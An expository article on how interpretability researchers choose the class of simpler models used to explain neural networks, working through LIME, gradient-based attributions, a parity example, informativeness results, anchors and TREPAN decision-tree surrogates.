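# Choosing the class of models that may count as explanations of a neural network

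## What it means to explain a network with a simpler model

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain why trained neural networks give the outputs they do. In much of this work, a researcher takes a network that is too large to read and looks for a smaller model that behaves like it or works the same way inside. The smaller model might be a short weighted sum, a decision tree, a program of a few lines, or a diagram of the few components that matter for one task. Before searching, the researcher must choose the explanatory class, which is the set of models that may count as explanations.

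Even people who can inspect all of a network need a simpler substitute for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every weight, can compute the output for any input and can alter any internal value as precisely as they like, yet the system remains hard to understand. They already have a complete description, but it is far too long and isn't in terms that people can readily interpret.

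### Networks, transformers and interventions

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. It is made of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, often one that turns negative values into zero. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on a large set of examples. A neuron's activation is its output for a particular input. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

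The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a vector to each. Every layer adds to the vector at each position, and the running total is called the residual stream. Two parts of a layer write to the stream, attention and the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention carries information between positions. Each attention head computes a weight for every position it has access to and adds a weighted mix of the information from those positions. The MLP works on each position separately, with an ordinary layer of neurons between two matrix multiplications. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

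Intervening on a network means setting one of its internal values by hand, running the rest of the computation with that value, and observing the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical habits, treats a network together with its inputs as a causal model in which every activation is a variable. A question such as "what would the output be if this neuron had the value 3?" then has a definite answer that anyone with access to the weights can compute.

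### The general problem

Write *f* for the network and *G* for the explanatory class. Most searches for a simpler model are some version of this:

$$\min_{g \in G}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\ell(f(x), g(x))\big] + \lambda\,\Omega(g)$$

Here *P* is a stated distribution of inputs, ℓ measures the disagreement between the network and the candidate on one input, Ω measures the candidate's complexity, and λ sets how much disagreement is acceptable for a given reduction in complexity. A surrogate is a model *g* fitted to the network's outputs. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match the network's on inputs drawn from *P*.

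The best-known instance is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME puts the weight of *P* close to a single input, which makes the surrogate local, whereas a global surrogate has to match the network over the whole domain. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular explanation methods all fit a simple function to the network near one input, although several grew out of game theory or attempts to draw clean pictures. They differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of disagreement.

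Some methods require exact agreement, *g(x) = f(x)* for every input in the domain, and so don't trade any agreement for simplicity. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) set a minimum standard of agreement and look for the simplest explanation that meets it. They reason that researchers have the network's exact form, so there is no noise for a loose fit to smooth away, as there would be in a noisy dataset.

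The choice of *P* can reverse the explanation. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) trained a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then fitted linear classifiers to it inside circles of shrinking radius around one point. The coefficient of the first input was positive in the widest circle and negative in the smaller ones. Fidelity rose as the circles shrank, at least at first, but the surrogate described less of the network's behavior.

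Fidelity also measures only how closely a surrogate matches the network, so it relates to the world only through the network. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found cases in which surrogates closely matched a regression network but predicted the real target worse than linear models trained directly on the data. A good surrogate is evidence about the network, but it doesn't show whether the network is right.

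### Four decisions in the choice of a class

Choosing *G* means deciding four things, and a researcher who picks up an existing method usually inherits the decisions along with it.

Discussions of simpler models usually mention their form, which may be a linear model, decision tree, automaton, program or circuit. This form need not resemble the network's. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts surrogates in this respect with pruning, which removes parts of a network and leaves a smaller model of the same family.

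A class of models is also defined by its vocabulary, the set of features the models may use. LIME explains an image classifier in terms of super-pixels, patches of similar pixels that are either present or greyed out. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this must fail for a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No patch is responsible for the colour of the whole image, so no weighting of patches can express what the classifier does. A more elaborate form, such as a decision tree, would not help much if it used the same patches, because none of them represents sepia tone.

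A vocabulary can also include terms for single neurons inside the network, or for features, which are the properties of the input that the network represents internally. Much of the work on features relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode features in linear subspaces of their activations, usually along single directions that need not align with individual neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

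The size of an explanation needs its own limit, because nobody can take in a linear model with thousands of non-zero weights, even though its form is readable. For text, LIME caps the number of words at *K* by setting Ω to zero for explanations within the limit and to infinity for longer ones. Other methods measure size by the depth of a tree or the number of rules. Gauderis and colleagues concede that there is no universal unit, because the complexity of an explanation depends on the goals, prior knowledge and computing power of whoever has to understand it.

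The last decision is how the model's parts may be matched to the network's internals. A surrogate that only mimics outputs needs no such matching. But a researcher who claims that a variable of *g* corresponds to something inside *f* needs a rule for what counts as corresponding. The rule might require the variable to match one neuron, or one direction in a layer. It might also allow an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the network's activations so that parts of them can stand for the variables of an algorithm. This decision is the least visible of the four and possibly the most consequential, because a loose enough rule lets the same algorithm "match" networks that do not carry it out.

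### Behaviour and mechanism

An explanation of a network's behaviour gives the output for each input, while an explanation of its mechanism gives the steps by which the network computes that output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this difference using David Marr's 1982 distinction between what an information-processing system computes and why, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical machinery that runs them. Two systems can compute the same function with different algorithms, so an explanation of mechanism has to match the network's intermediate activations at its intermediate steps, as well as the network's outputs.

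Ribeiro and colleagues call a surrogate "locally faithful" when its outputs agree with the network's near one input, which is fidelity in the sense above. Here, faithfulness instead means the extent to which an explanation reflects the computation that produces the outputs. Researchers usually test it by intervening.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a toy example in which several explanations fit the same system. The input is a single bit *X*. Two internal nodes, *A* and *B*, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Suppose the admissible explanations are circuits, meaning subgraphs that suffice to reproduce the behaviour. To test a circuit, one sets every node outside it to zero and compares outputs. The circuit with *A* alone passes perfectly, as do the circuit with *B* alone and the circuit with both. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the one with both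 nodes but does not distinguish the other two, because swapping *A* and *B* leaves the system unchanged.

If we force *A* to 1 while the input is 0, the real system outputs 1. The explanation that contains only *B* leaves out *A*, so it wrongly predicts 0. Forcing *B* refutes the circuit that contains only *A* in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts the output correctly in both tests. To include such tests in the general problem, we only need to change the distribution *P* so that it covers questions about the network, including questions about interventions, instead of only inputs.

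### What the network might have been

A second class is easy to confuse with the first. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) begins with the set of functions that the network might be, given what we already know about it. This is the plausible-function class, *F*. It could contain every function a given training procedure can produce, every decision tree of depth three, or, if we know very little, every differentiable function.

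Seeing the network's prediction at a point *x₀* rules out the members of *F* that predict something else there. A useful explanation should rule out more. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if the functions that remain after it form a strictly less complex set than those left by the prediction alone. They measure complexity with Rademacher complexity, which is how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

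One possible explanation is the gradient at *x₀*, the slope of the output with respect to each input. If *F* contains only linear functions, the prediction and the gradient together determine the network everywhere. If *F* contains all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1, the same gradient is uninformative, because one can bend any such function in a tiny region around *x₀* to give it the required slope without changing its values at any finite sample of other points. The explanation has the same form and length in both cases, and only the background knowledge differs.

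So *G* is a decision about which answers to accept, and *F* is what we know about the thing being explained. Shrinking *G* does not shrink *F*. For example, deciding to explain a network only with linear models is no evidence that the network is close to linear. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as measuring fidelity over a region. Günther and colleagues find that a gradient can become informative when it comes with an assurance that it stays valid throughout a neighbourhood of the point.

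### Parity and the lookup table

A small function makes the trouble with choosing *G* concrete. The parity of a string of *n* bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathrm{parity}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = (x_1 + \dots + x_n) \bmod 2$$

The string 10110 has three ones, so its parity is 1. Flipping any bit of any string changes its parity.

Suppose a network has learned the parity of *n*-bit strings without error, and we explain it with a lookup table that lists the network's output for every possible string. The table has 2ⁿ rows, which is 8 for three bits and a little over a million for twenty. Its fidelity is perfect on every distribution of inputs. But every one of the 2^(2ⁿ) functions from *n* bits to one bit has an equally faithful table of the same length. If *G* is the class of all such tables, the search succeeds whatever the network does, and the complexity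 term, counted in rows, is always the same.

The table is about as informative as an explanation can be in Günther and colleagues' sense, because it narrows the class of plausible functions to a single function on these inputs. One row of it, the network's own prediction returned as the explanation, is their example of something perfectly faithful and entirely trivial. Yet a reader with all million rows may never notice that the output depends on whether the number of ones is odd. The table also doesn't show how the network computes its output. Two networks could produce the same table, one by adding up the ones and checking whether the total is odd, the other by keeping a single bit and flipping it each time it reads a one.

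Researchers use this table in practice as a baseline to improve on. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), the naive baseline describes an MLP by listing its output for every possible input, which takes a number of operations proportional to the number of inputs times the number of weights. The goal is an explanation that one can check in time proportional to the sum of those two numbers.

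A class that excludes most lookup tables also excludes most functions. A match between one of its members and the network could therefore have failed, and that seems to be a large part of the match's value. But the restriction can also hide what the network does. LIME, for example, would still return a list of weighted patches for the sepia classifier. Linear models, trees, automata, programs and circuits each treat parity differently, and for each we can ask what the restriction adds to the explanation and what it hides.

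## Linear models fitted around one prediction

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so anyone who understands the features can read it. Few networks are close to linear over their whole domain, so LIME fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near a single input. After 2016 this became one of the standard ways to explain a prediction.

### How LIME builds an explanation

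LIME first splits the input into components, such as the words of a document or the patches of an image. It then makes a few thousand variants of the input by removing random subsets of the components. The network classifies each variant, and LIME fits the linear model to the outputs.

Variants close to the original count for more. Ribeiro and colleagues give a variant *z* of the input *x* the weight

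$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

where *D* is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. LIME then looks for the linear model with the smallest weighted squared error that uses at most *K* components. Trying every set of *K* components would take too long, so the algorithm picks *K* of them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and refits the weights of those by ordinary least squares.

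The result is a short list of words, each with a weight that is positive if the word pushes the output towards the class in question and negative if it pushes the output away. LIME never uses anything inside the network, so it works on any classifier but explains only the classifier's behaviour.

The best-known results concern classifiers that made correct predictions for bad reasons. One classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanations gave weight to words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects.

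In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

These are real successes, but LIME's vocabulary could express both flaws, since a header word is a word and snow fills patches of an image. For the paper's main test of accuracy, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten words per review, and LIME recovered over 90% of those words. The classifiers and the explanations again shared a vocabulary, so the test could not show what happens when they don't. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a network may be too non-linear near the input for any linear model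 to be faithful to it there, and they suggest measuring the fit on the variants and showing it to the user.

Local linear models are still in use with other kinds of features. *LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2026) fits a locally linear surrogate to a large language model and uses the reasons the model gives for its answer as features. The weights describe how reliably the stated reasons relate to the prediction.

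### Eight methods as one kind of fit

LIME and seven other methods score the features of an input by importance. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* proves that each does so with a local fit, choosing the linear model that best matches the network on random perturbations of *x₀*, the input to be explained.

| Method | Perturbation of *x₀* | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | add random noise | outputs |
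| SmoothGrad | add random noise | gradients |
| Vanilla Gradients | add noise that shrinks to nothing | gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | multiply the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1 | gradients |
| Gradient × Input | multiply the whole input by a factor just below 1 | gradients |
| LIME | switch features off, favouring variants close to *x₀* | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | switch features off, favouring variants with nearly all or nearly none of them | outputs |
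| Occlusion | switch off one feature at a time | the resulting drop in output |

The proof for SmoothGrad illustrates the others. A linear model's gradient is its weight vector **w** at every input. To match the network's gradients on noisy copies of *x₀*, we choose **w** to minimise the average of ‖∇*f*(*x₀* + ξ) − **w**‖² over the noise ξ. The mean of a set of vectors minimises the average squared distance to them, so **w** is the average gradient over the noisy copies, which is what SmoothGrad computes. As the noise shrinks, this average approaches the gradient at *x₀*.

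On this view, two methods can disagree about a prediction without either being wrong, because each describes a different neighbourhood. The paper offers one test that doesn't depend on the neighbourhood. If the network is itself linear, a method should be able to return its weights. When the inputs are real numbers, the methods that add noise pass. The other five return each weight multiplied by its feature's value, and the paper confirmed this on a linear regression that predicted life expectancy from twenty national statistics. A user who reads these products as weights will misjudge how the output responds to a change in the input.

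Switching features off can also miss a feature's effect entirely. Suppose the output is sin(*wx*) and *wx* equals π at the input being explained. The output is zero both at that input and when the feature is off, so the fitted weight is zero even though a small change in *x* would change the output.

The choice of neighbourhood also affects benchmarks. A common way to compare methods is to perturb the features each method ranks as least important and measure how much the output changes, with a smaller change counting as better. On a three-layer network for the life-expectancy data, the methods that switch features off did best when the test replaced features with zero, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best when the test added noise. Such a benchmark partly measures whether the method and the test use the same perturbation.

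### The no-free-lunch theorem

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* turns this dependence on the neighbourhood into a theorem. Let *d* measure how far the network is from the whole explanatory class *G*:

$$d(f,G) = \min_{g\in G}\ \max_{x}\ \ell(f(x),g(x))$$

Here *d* is the smallest worst-case error over the domain that any member of *G* achieves. By the theorem, however closely an explanation *g\** from *G* matches the network in its own neighbourhood, another neighbourhood of *x₀* contains an input where the error of *g\** is at least *d*.

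The proof uses a neighbourhood that stretches from *x₀* to the input where *g\** has its largest error. That error is at least *d*, because *d* is the smallest maximum error of any member of *G*.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The second neighbourhood may span the whole domain, so the theorem doesn't show that an explanation fails anywhere close to *x₀*. It also applies only to the largest error, not the average. If the network belongs to *G*, then *d* is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. The result is still useful because it shows that, when the network lies outside *G*, "the best linear explanation of this prediction" has no meaning until the neighbourhood is specified.

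### Parity near one string

With parity, we can compute exactly how much the neighbourhood matters. Suppose a network gives the correct parity of every *n*-bit string, and we make variants of one string *x₀* by flipping each bit independently with probability *p*. Let *sᵢ* be −1 if bit *i* was flipped and +1 otherwise. Let *y* be −1 if the parity changed and +1 otherwise. Each flip reverses the parity, so *y* is the product *s₁s₂…sₙ*.

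We want the linear model *b* + *w₁s₁* + … + *wₙsₙ* with the smallest mean squared error. Since the bits flip independently, each weight *wᵢ* is the slope from regressing *y* on *sᵢ* alone, which is the covariance of *y* and *sᵢ* divided by the variance of *sᵢ*.

Write μ = 1 − 2*p* for the mean of *sᵢ*. Its square is always 1, so its variance is 1 − μ². The mean of *y* is μⁿ. Multiplying *y* by *sᵢ* cancels bit *i* and leaves the product of the other *n* − 1 bits, whose mean is μⁿ⁻¹. Therefore

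$$w_i = \frac{\mu^{n-1}-\mu^{n}\cdot\mu}{1-\mu^2} = \mu^{n-1} = (1-2p)^{n-1}$$

and the share of the variance of *y* that the model explains is

$$R^2 = \frac{n\,\mu^{2(n-1)}(1-\mu^2)}{1-\mu^{2n}}$$

For strings of ten bits this gives:

| Flip probability *p* | Average number of flips | Every weight | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.13 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

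A neighbourhood that changes one bit in ten on average is already too wide for a linear model to fit well. If LIME draws its variants uniformly from all strings and uses Euclidean distance, its weighting has the same effect as flipping each bit with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(1/σ²)). A small increase in σ, from 0.47 to 0.67, then raises *p* from 0.01 to 0.1, and the linear model loses most of its fit.

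The good fit at *p* = 0.01 is also less impressive than it looks, because about 90% of the variants are *x₀* itself and another 9% differ from it in one bit. The model gives 0.98 at *x₀*, where the correct value is +1, and −0.68 one flip away, where it is −1. Two flips away, the model gives −2.35, but the correct value is +1 again. For parity, the distance *d* in the no-free-lunch theorem is 1 in absolute error, because no linear model has a lower worst-case error than the constant 0. The model's error two flips from *x₀* is 3.35, which is larger than *d*.

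The narrow fit also does not distinguish parity from other functions. Suppose a network has memorised *x₀*, giving +1 for that string and −1 for all others. At *p* = 0.01, the same calculation gives a linear model with ten equal weights of 0.91 that explains 96% of the variance, a better fit than for parity. The fits differ more at *p* = 0.1, where the linear model explains 59% of the variance for the memoriser and 7% for parity. It therefore helps to fit at several widths and report the quality of each fit along with the weights.

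Equal weights at least show correctly that every bit matters equally to parity. A cap on the number of weights would hide this. With *K* = 5, the algorithm has to drop five of the ten bits, with no basis for choosing which. The reader would see a list of five important bits, selected by chance in the sampling.

### Choosing a width

*A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason not to always use the narrowest neighbourhood that fits, despite the parity example. It studies methods that fit all their local models to one fixed sample of real data, unlike LIME, which generates new variants of each input. The methods it studies can overfit when neighbourhoods are narrow, so their explanations match the network on the sample but fail on new inputs.

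Li and colleagues' bound on the error for new inputs has two parts. One is the error on the sample, which tends to grow as neighbourhoods widen, because each linear model has to fit a larger region. The other is a penalty that grows as neighbourhoods narrow and overlap less. The penalty depends on a factor that ranges from 1, when all the neighbourhoods coincide, to √*m*, when those around the *m* data points don't overlap at all. In their experiments on standard regression datasets, the gap between the error on seen and unseen data shrank with wider neighbourhoods.

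LIME avoids part of this problem because it can always generate more variants. But *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* notes that LIME's implementations, as far as its authors know, do not hold any variants back for validation, so they can also overfit when there are few variants. Neither paper gives a width that suits every purpose. A loan applicant who wants to know how another thousand dollars of income would affect the prediction needs a neighbourhood at least that wide, however well or poorly the linear model fits there.

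### Linear fits to the whole domain

At *p* = 0.5 the variants of *x₀* cover all strings equally, so the local surrogate becomes a global one. Eshbaugh measures how well such a surrogate fits a regression network. His linearity score is the share of the variance in the network's outputs that the best linear model explains. This is the *R²* from the parity calculation, with the network's output in place of *y*.

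On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the score was 0.9186, so the linear surrogate reproduced most of what the network did. But it predicted the actual costs less well, with an *R²* of 0.67 compared with the network's 0.87. A linear model that Eshbaugh trained directly on the costs reached 0.78.

Part of this result follows from the definition of least squares. The model fitted directly to the costs is the linear model closest to them, so no linear surrogate can fit the same data better. Only the size of the gap is informative, and 0.11 is suspiciously large. If the surrogate were the exact least-squares fit to the network on that data, the gap would equal the part of the network's error that is linear in the inputs. The network's total error is 0.13, so a linear correction would then have raised its *R²* from 0.87 to about 0.98, which is hard to believe of a trained network. Some of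 the gap probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted the surrogate, or from differences between training and test data.

The network beat direct linear regression by 0.09, and the surrogate missed about 8% of the variance in the network's outputs. The missed variance is large enough to include the network's entire advantage over linear regression.

Eshbaugh's experiment on California house prices supports the same conclusion. He trained a network on districts in the middle 80% of incomes and compared it with its linear surrogate. The surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in that range but better in the richest tenth, which was not in the training data for either. The linearity score was about 0.65 in both groups, so it did not indicate the reversal.

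### When an explanation rules anything out

High fidelity in a neighbourhood is a fact about the inputs someone sampled. Whether it supports conclusions about other inputs depends on what functions the network might be. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, the first version of the paper now titled *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, make this exact by comparing two sets. Let *F* be the plausible-function class and *E*(*f*, *x₀*) the explanation that a method gives for the network *f* at *x₀*. Then

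$$F_{\text{predict}} = \{h\in F : h(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$F_{\text{explain}} = \{h\in F_{\text{predict}} : E(h,x_0)=E(f,x_0)\}$$

The first set contains every plausible function that agrees with the network's prediction. The second contains only the functions from the first that would also have received the same explanation.

An explanation is not necessarily useful just because the second set is smaller. Suppose we know that *f* is a decision tree of depth three on continuous inputs. A tree's output is flat except at its splits, so its gradient is almost always zero. Learning that the gradient at *x₀* is zero excludes only the trees with a split exactly through *x₀*, so we learn almost nothing about *f*.

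So Günther and colleagues compare how flexible the two sets are, using Rademacher complexity. Draw *m* inputs at random and label each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. Then find the function in the set *H* that agrees best with the labels, and average its agreement over many repetitions:

$$R_m(H) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\sigma}\Big[\sup_{h\in H}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\Big]$$

Here σᵢ is the label of the input *xᵢ*. If the functions take values between −1 and 1, a set that can fit any labels scores 1. A set with a single function scores 0, because the coin-toss labels cancel on average. An explanation is informative if *R*ₘ(*F*explain) is strictly less than *R*ₘ(*F*predict).

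This definition completes the earlier argument about gradients. In that argument, *F* contains every differentiable function with values between −1 and 1, and bending a function near *x₀* gives it the required slope. With probability 1, none of the random points is *x₀*, so the bend can be made narrow enough to leave them all out. The function in *F*predict that fits the labels best therefore has a bent copy in *F*explain that fits them exactly as well, and the two complexities are equal.

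The argument depends on functions that can turn sharply. Capping their steepness doesn't prevent sharp turns, because a function can still change from one permitted slope to another over a tiny distance. Günther and colleagues show that gradients become informative once the rate at which the slope changes is also capped. If the gradient's length never exceeds α, the prediction at *x₀* alone confines the function at distance *r* from *x₀* to a band of α*r* on either side of that prediction. If the gradient also changes by at most β per unit of distance, knowing the gradient at *x₀* confines the function to within β*r*²/2 of a straight line. For small *r*, the second band is much narrower.

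A function can be simple overall and still have uninformative gradients. Günther and colleagues also consider functions that stay within a small distance ε of a straight line but may wiggle inside that margin. The gradient at a point then reflects only the wiggle, even when the function is known to be nearly linear. A linear model fitted over a wider neighbourhood would be far more informative because it averages over the wiggles.

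Parity shows how much the answer depends on *F*. Suppose that all we know about a network is that it maps ten bits to +1 or −1. Learning what happens when each bit of *x₀* is flipped on its own gives us the network's output on ten more strings, so we know it for eleven of the 1,024. The Rademacher complexity for a sample of one random string falls from 1,023/1,024 to 1,013/1,024, which counts as informative, though barely.

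If we know instead that the network computes the parity of some unknown subset of the bits, the same ten flips reveal the subset. Flipping a bit changes the output exactly when the bit belongs to the subset, so only one function remains and the complexity is zero. The fitted weights would also reveal the subset, because for any *p* below one half they are exactly zero for bits outside it and positive for bits inside it. A linear model that explains 7% of the variance can then identify the function completely, because we already know that the function is a parity, which the linear form cannot express.

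### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

The weakness of gradients may be due to how local they are. SHAP, the method behind KernelSHAP, uses much more of the domain. It reveals the features of *x₀* in every possible order, fills in the hidden ones from the data, and scores each feature by the average change in the output when that feature is revealed. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the network's average output.

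Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative too if *F* contains all decision trees of unlimited depth. The scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with *x₀*. A deep enough tree can fit any finite sample using tiny leaves that avoid those points, and its other leaves can be set to produce any required scores. The result also holds for sums of one-feature functions that can be arbitrarily jagged, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution at *x₀* exactly for such sums. Limiting the depth of the trees makes SHAP informative again if the sample is large enough.

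Anchors are rules that hold for most inputs in a box around *x₀*. An anchor is informative even for trees of unlimited depth if every input in the box gets the same label. Any fixed share of exceptions, however small, makes it uninformative, because a deep tree can put the exceptions anywhere in the box.

A counterfactual explanation is an input with a different label from *x₀*, ideally one close to *x₀*. If it is provably the closest such input, every input closer to *x₀* has the same label as *x₀*, and the explanation is informative even for very large classes of models. In practice, algorithms stop at a nearby input without proving that none is closer. This gives the label of only one more point, which can't be used to infer the label of any other point when the class of models is large.

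A guarantee about a whole region can make all of these methods informative without shrinking *F*. For gradients, Günther and colleagues add a radius *r*, a number δ, and a guarantee that within distance *r* of *x₀* the gradient changes by at most δ per unit of distance. The gradient is then informative for any differentiable function of bounded steepness. But someone has to examine the network to establish the guarantee, because the gradient itself doesn't show whether it holds.

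In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) show what such assurances might look like to the people who receive them. In their example, an applicant who was refused a loan learns that she would have been approved with a larger account balance. She will assume that an even larger balance would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. For a complicated classifier, either assumption may be false.

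Their remedy is a card that the lender issues with the explanation. One card, for a classifier trained on German credit data, tells an applicant to open a savings account with at least 100 marks. It says that opening a checking account would void this advice, and that a change in job or number of dependants might alter the decision. It also says that similar applicants would get the same advice if they are under 26.5 years old and have no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings. Because this classifier is a decision tree, the lender can read these limits off its branches, whereas someone would have to prove them for a neural network.

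## Decision trees and rules

A decision tree lets a feature's effect depend on the values of other features, which a linear model can't do because it gives each feature a single weight. Each internal node holds a test, such as whether a patient is over 60, and the result determines which branch the input follows. The leaf it reaches holds the prediction. The tests along each path from the root to a leaf form an if-then rule, so a tree is also a set of rules, exactly one of which applies to each input.

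### Growing a tree on a network's answers

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that uses the network as an oracle that returns a class for any input. Ordinary tree learners divide the examples at every split, so the lowest tests rest on very few of them. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the way to a node. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each split. It draws each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, so some of the generated inputs combine values that rarely or never occur together.

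TREPAN always expands the node where the tree can gain the most fidelity to the network. It scores each node by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. A node that 10% of inputs reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it before a node that 40% of inputs reach, with 10% disagreement, which scores 0.04.

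A test in a TREPAN tree can be an "m-of-n" test, which is true when at least *m* of its *n* conditions are true. To build one, TREPAN starts with the single-feature test that best separates the classes and adds conditions one at a time while the separation improves. A node becomes a leaf once almost all its inputs belong to one class, and the tree stops growing at 15 internal nodes.

Craven and Shavlik tried this on four datasets, using networks with at most one hidden layer of 40 units. As a baseline, they trained decision trees directly on the data with C4.5, a standard algorithm.

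| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, C4.5 | Internal nodes, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

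The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four datasets. They were also smaller, although an m-of-n test takes longer to read than a single-feature test.

The network's accuracy is a useful baseline for judging these seemingly high fidelity figures. On the promoter examples, the network agrees with the correct labels 90.6% of the time but with TREPAN's tree only 85.7% of the time, so the correct labels match the network better than its explanation does. The same holds for protein-coding DNA. The heart-disease tree did much better. The network was wrong on 15.5% of the examples and the tree disagreed with it on only 5.9%, so the tree must have reproduced most of the network's mistakes.

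TREPAN chooses each test without looking ahead. Newer algorithms search for the best tree of a given size. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that these algorithms could build surrogates if given the network's outputs in place of the true labels. For trees trained on data rather than a network's outputs, several studies found that such a search improved accuracy by a few percentage points.

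### Anchors

A global tree has the drawback that its reader can't easily tell where it matches the network and where it doesn't. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed giving the reader one rule at a time, with a stated reach. An anchor for an input *x* is a list of conditions *A* that *x* satisfies and that nearly settle the network's prediction. If *D* is a distribution of perturbed inputs, the anchor's precision and coverage are

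$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\Pr_{z\sim D}\big[f(z)=f(x)\mid A(z)=1\big],\qquad \mathrm{cov}(A)=\Pr_{z\sim D}\big[A(z)=1\big]$$

The search looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. It starts with the empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. It uses most of its queries on candidates that are hard to tell apart.

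For a network that classified the sentiment of reviews, the words "not" and "bad" together anchored a positive prediction. LIME had given "not" a positive weight in one sentence, which would mislead a reader who applied that weight to "not good". For another network, which answered questions about a photograph of a dog, the word "What" alone anchored the answer "dog", which the network gave even when the question was about a toenail in a flowchart.

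Anchors gain precision by applying to fewer inputs. On three tabular datasets, anchors for a network with two layers of 50 units had an average precision between 93.4% and 96.7% on unseen inputs. The average anchor applied to 16.6% of inputs in the loan data, 7.6% in the income data and 1.1% in the rearrest data. Near a decision boundary, an anchor can need so many conditions that it almost copies the input. For one person in the income data, to whom the model gave a 0.57 probability of earning above $50,000, the anchor had nine of a possible twelve conditions.

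Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well 26 students could predict a model's output on new inputs. After one explanation on the income data, students with an anchor were right every time they made a prediction, while those with a LIME explanation were right 68.3% of the time. The anchor group made predictions for 43.1% of the inputs, compared with 89.2% for the LIME group. After a second explanation, precision was similar, at 87.4% with anchors and 89.9% with LIME. Anchors seem to have mainly helped the students judge when to say "I don't know". That judgment still depends on *D*, and the 5% of exceptions that the threshold allows is enough to make an anchor uninformative in Günther and colleagues' sense when the class of plausible functions is large.

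### Diagonal boundaries

Most trees test one feature at a time, so their decision boundaries are parallel to the axes. Suppose a network's inputs are points in the unit square and it outputs 1 when *x₁* + *x₂* > 1. A linear model can represent this function exactly, but a tree has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. It can cut the square into *k* vertical strips of equal width and split each strip once, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. Each strip then contains two misclassified triangles with a total area of 1/(4*k*²), so the tree is wrong on 1/(4*k*) of the square.

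With eight strips, the tree needs 15 internal nodes, exactly TREPAN's limit, and has an error of about 3%. Halving the error requires twice as many leaves. The reader would get sixteen rules about ranges of *x₁* and *x₂*, none of which includes the sum. With five features in the sum instead of two, the same construction needs up to 8⁴ = 4,096 columns instead of eight strips.

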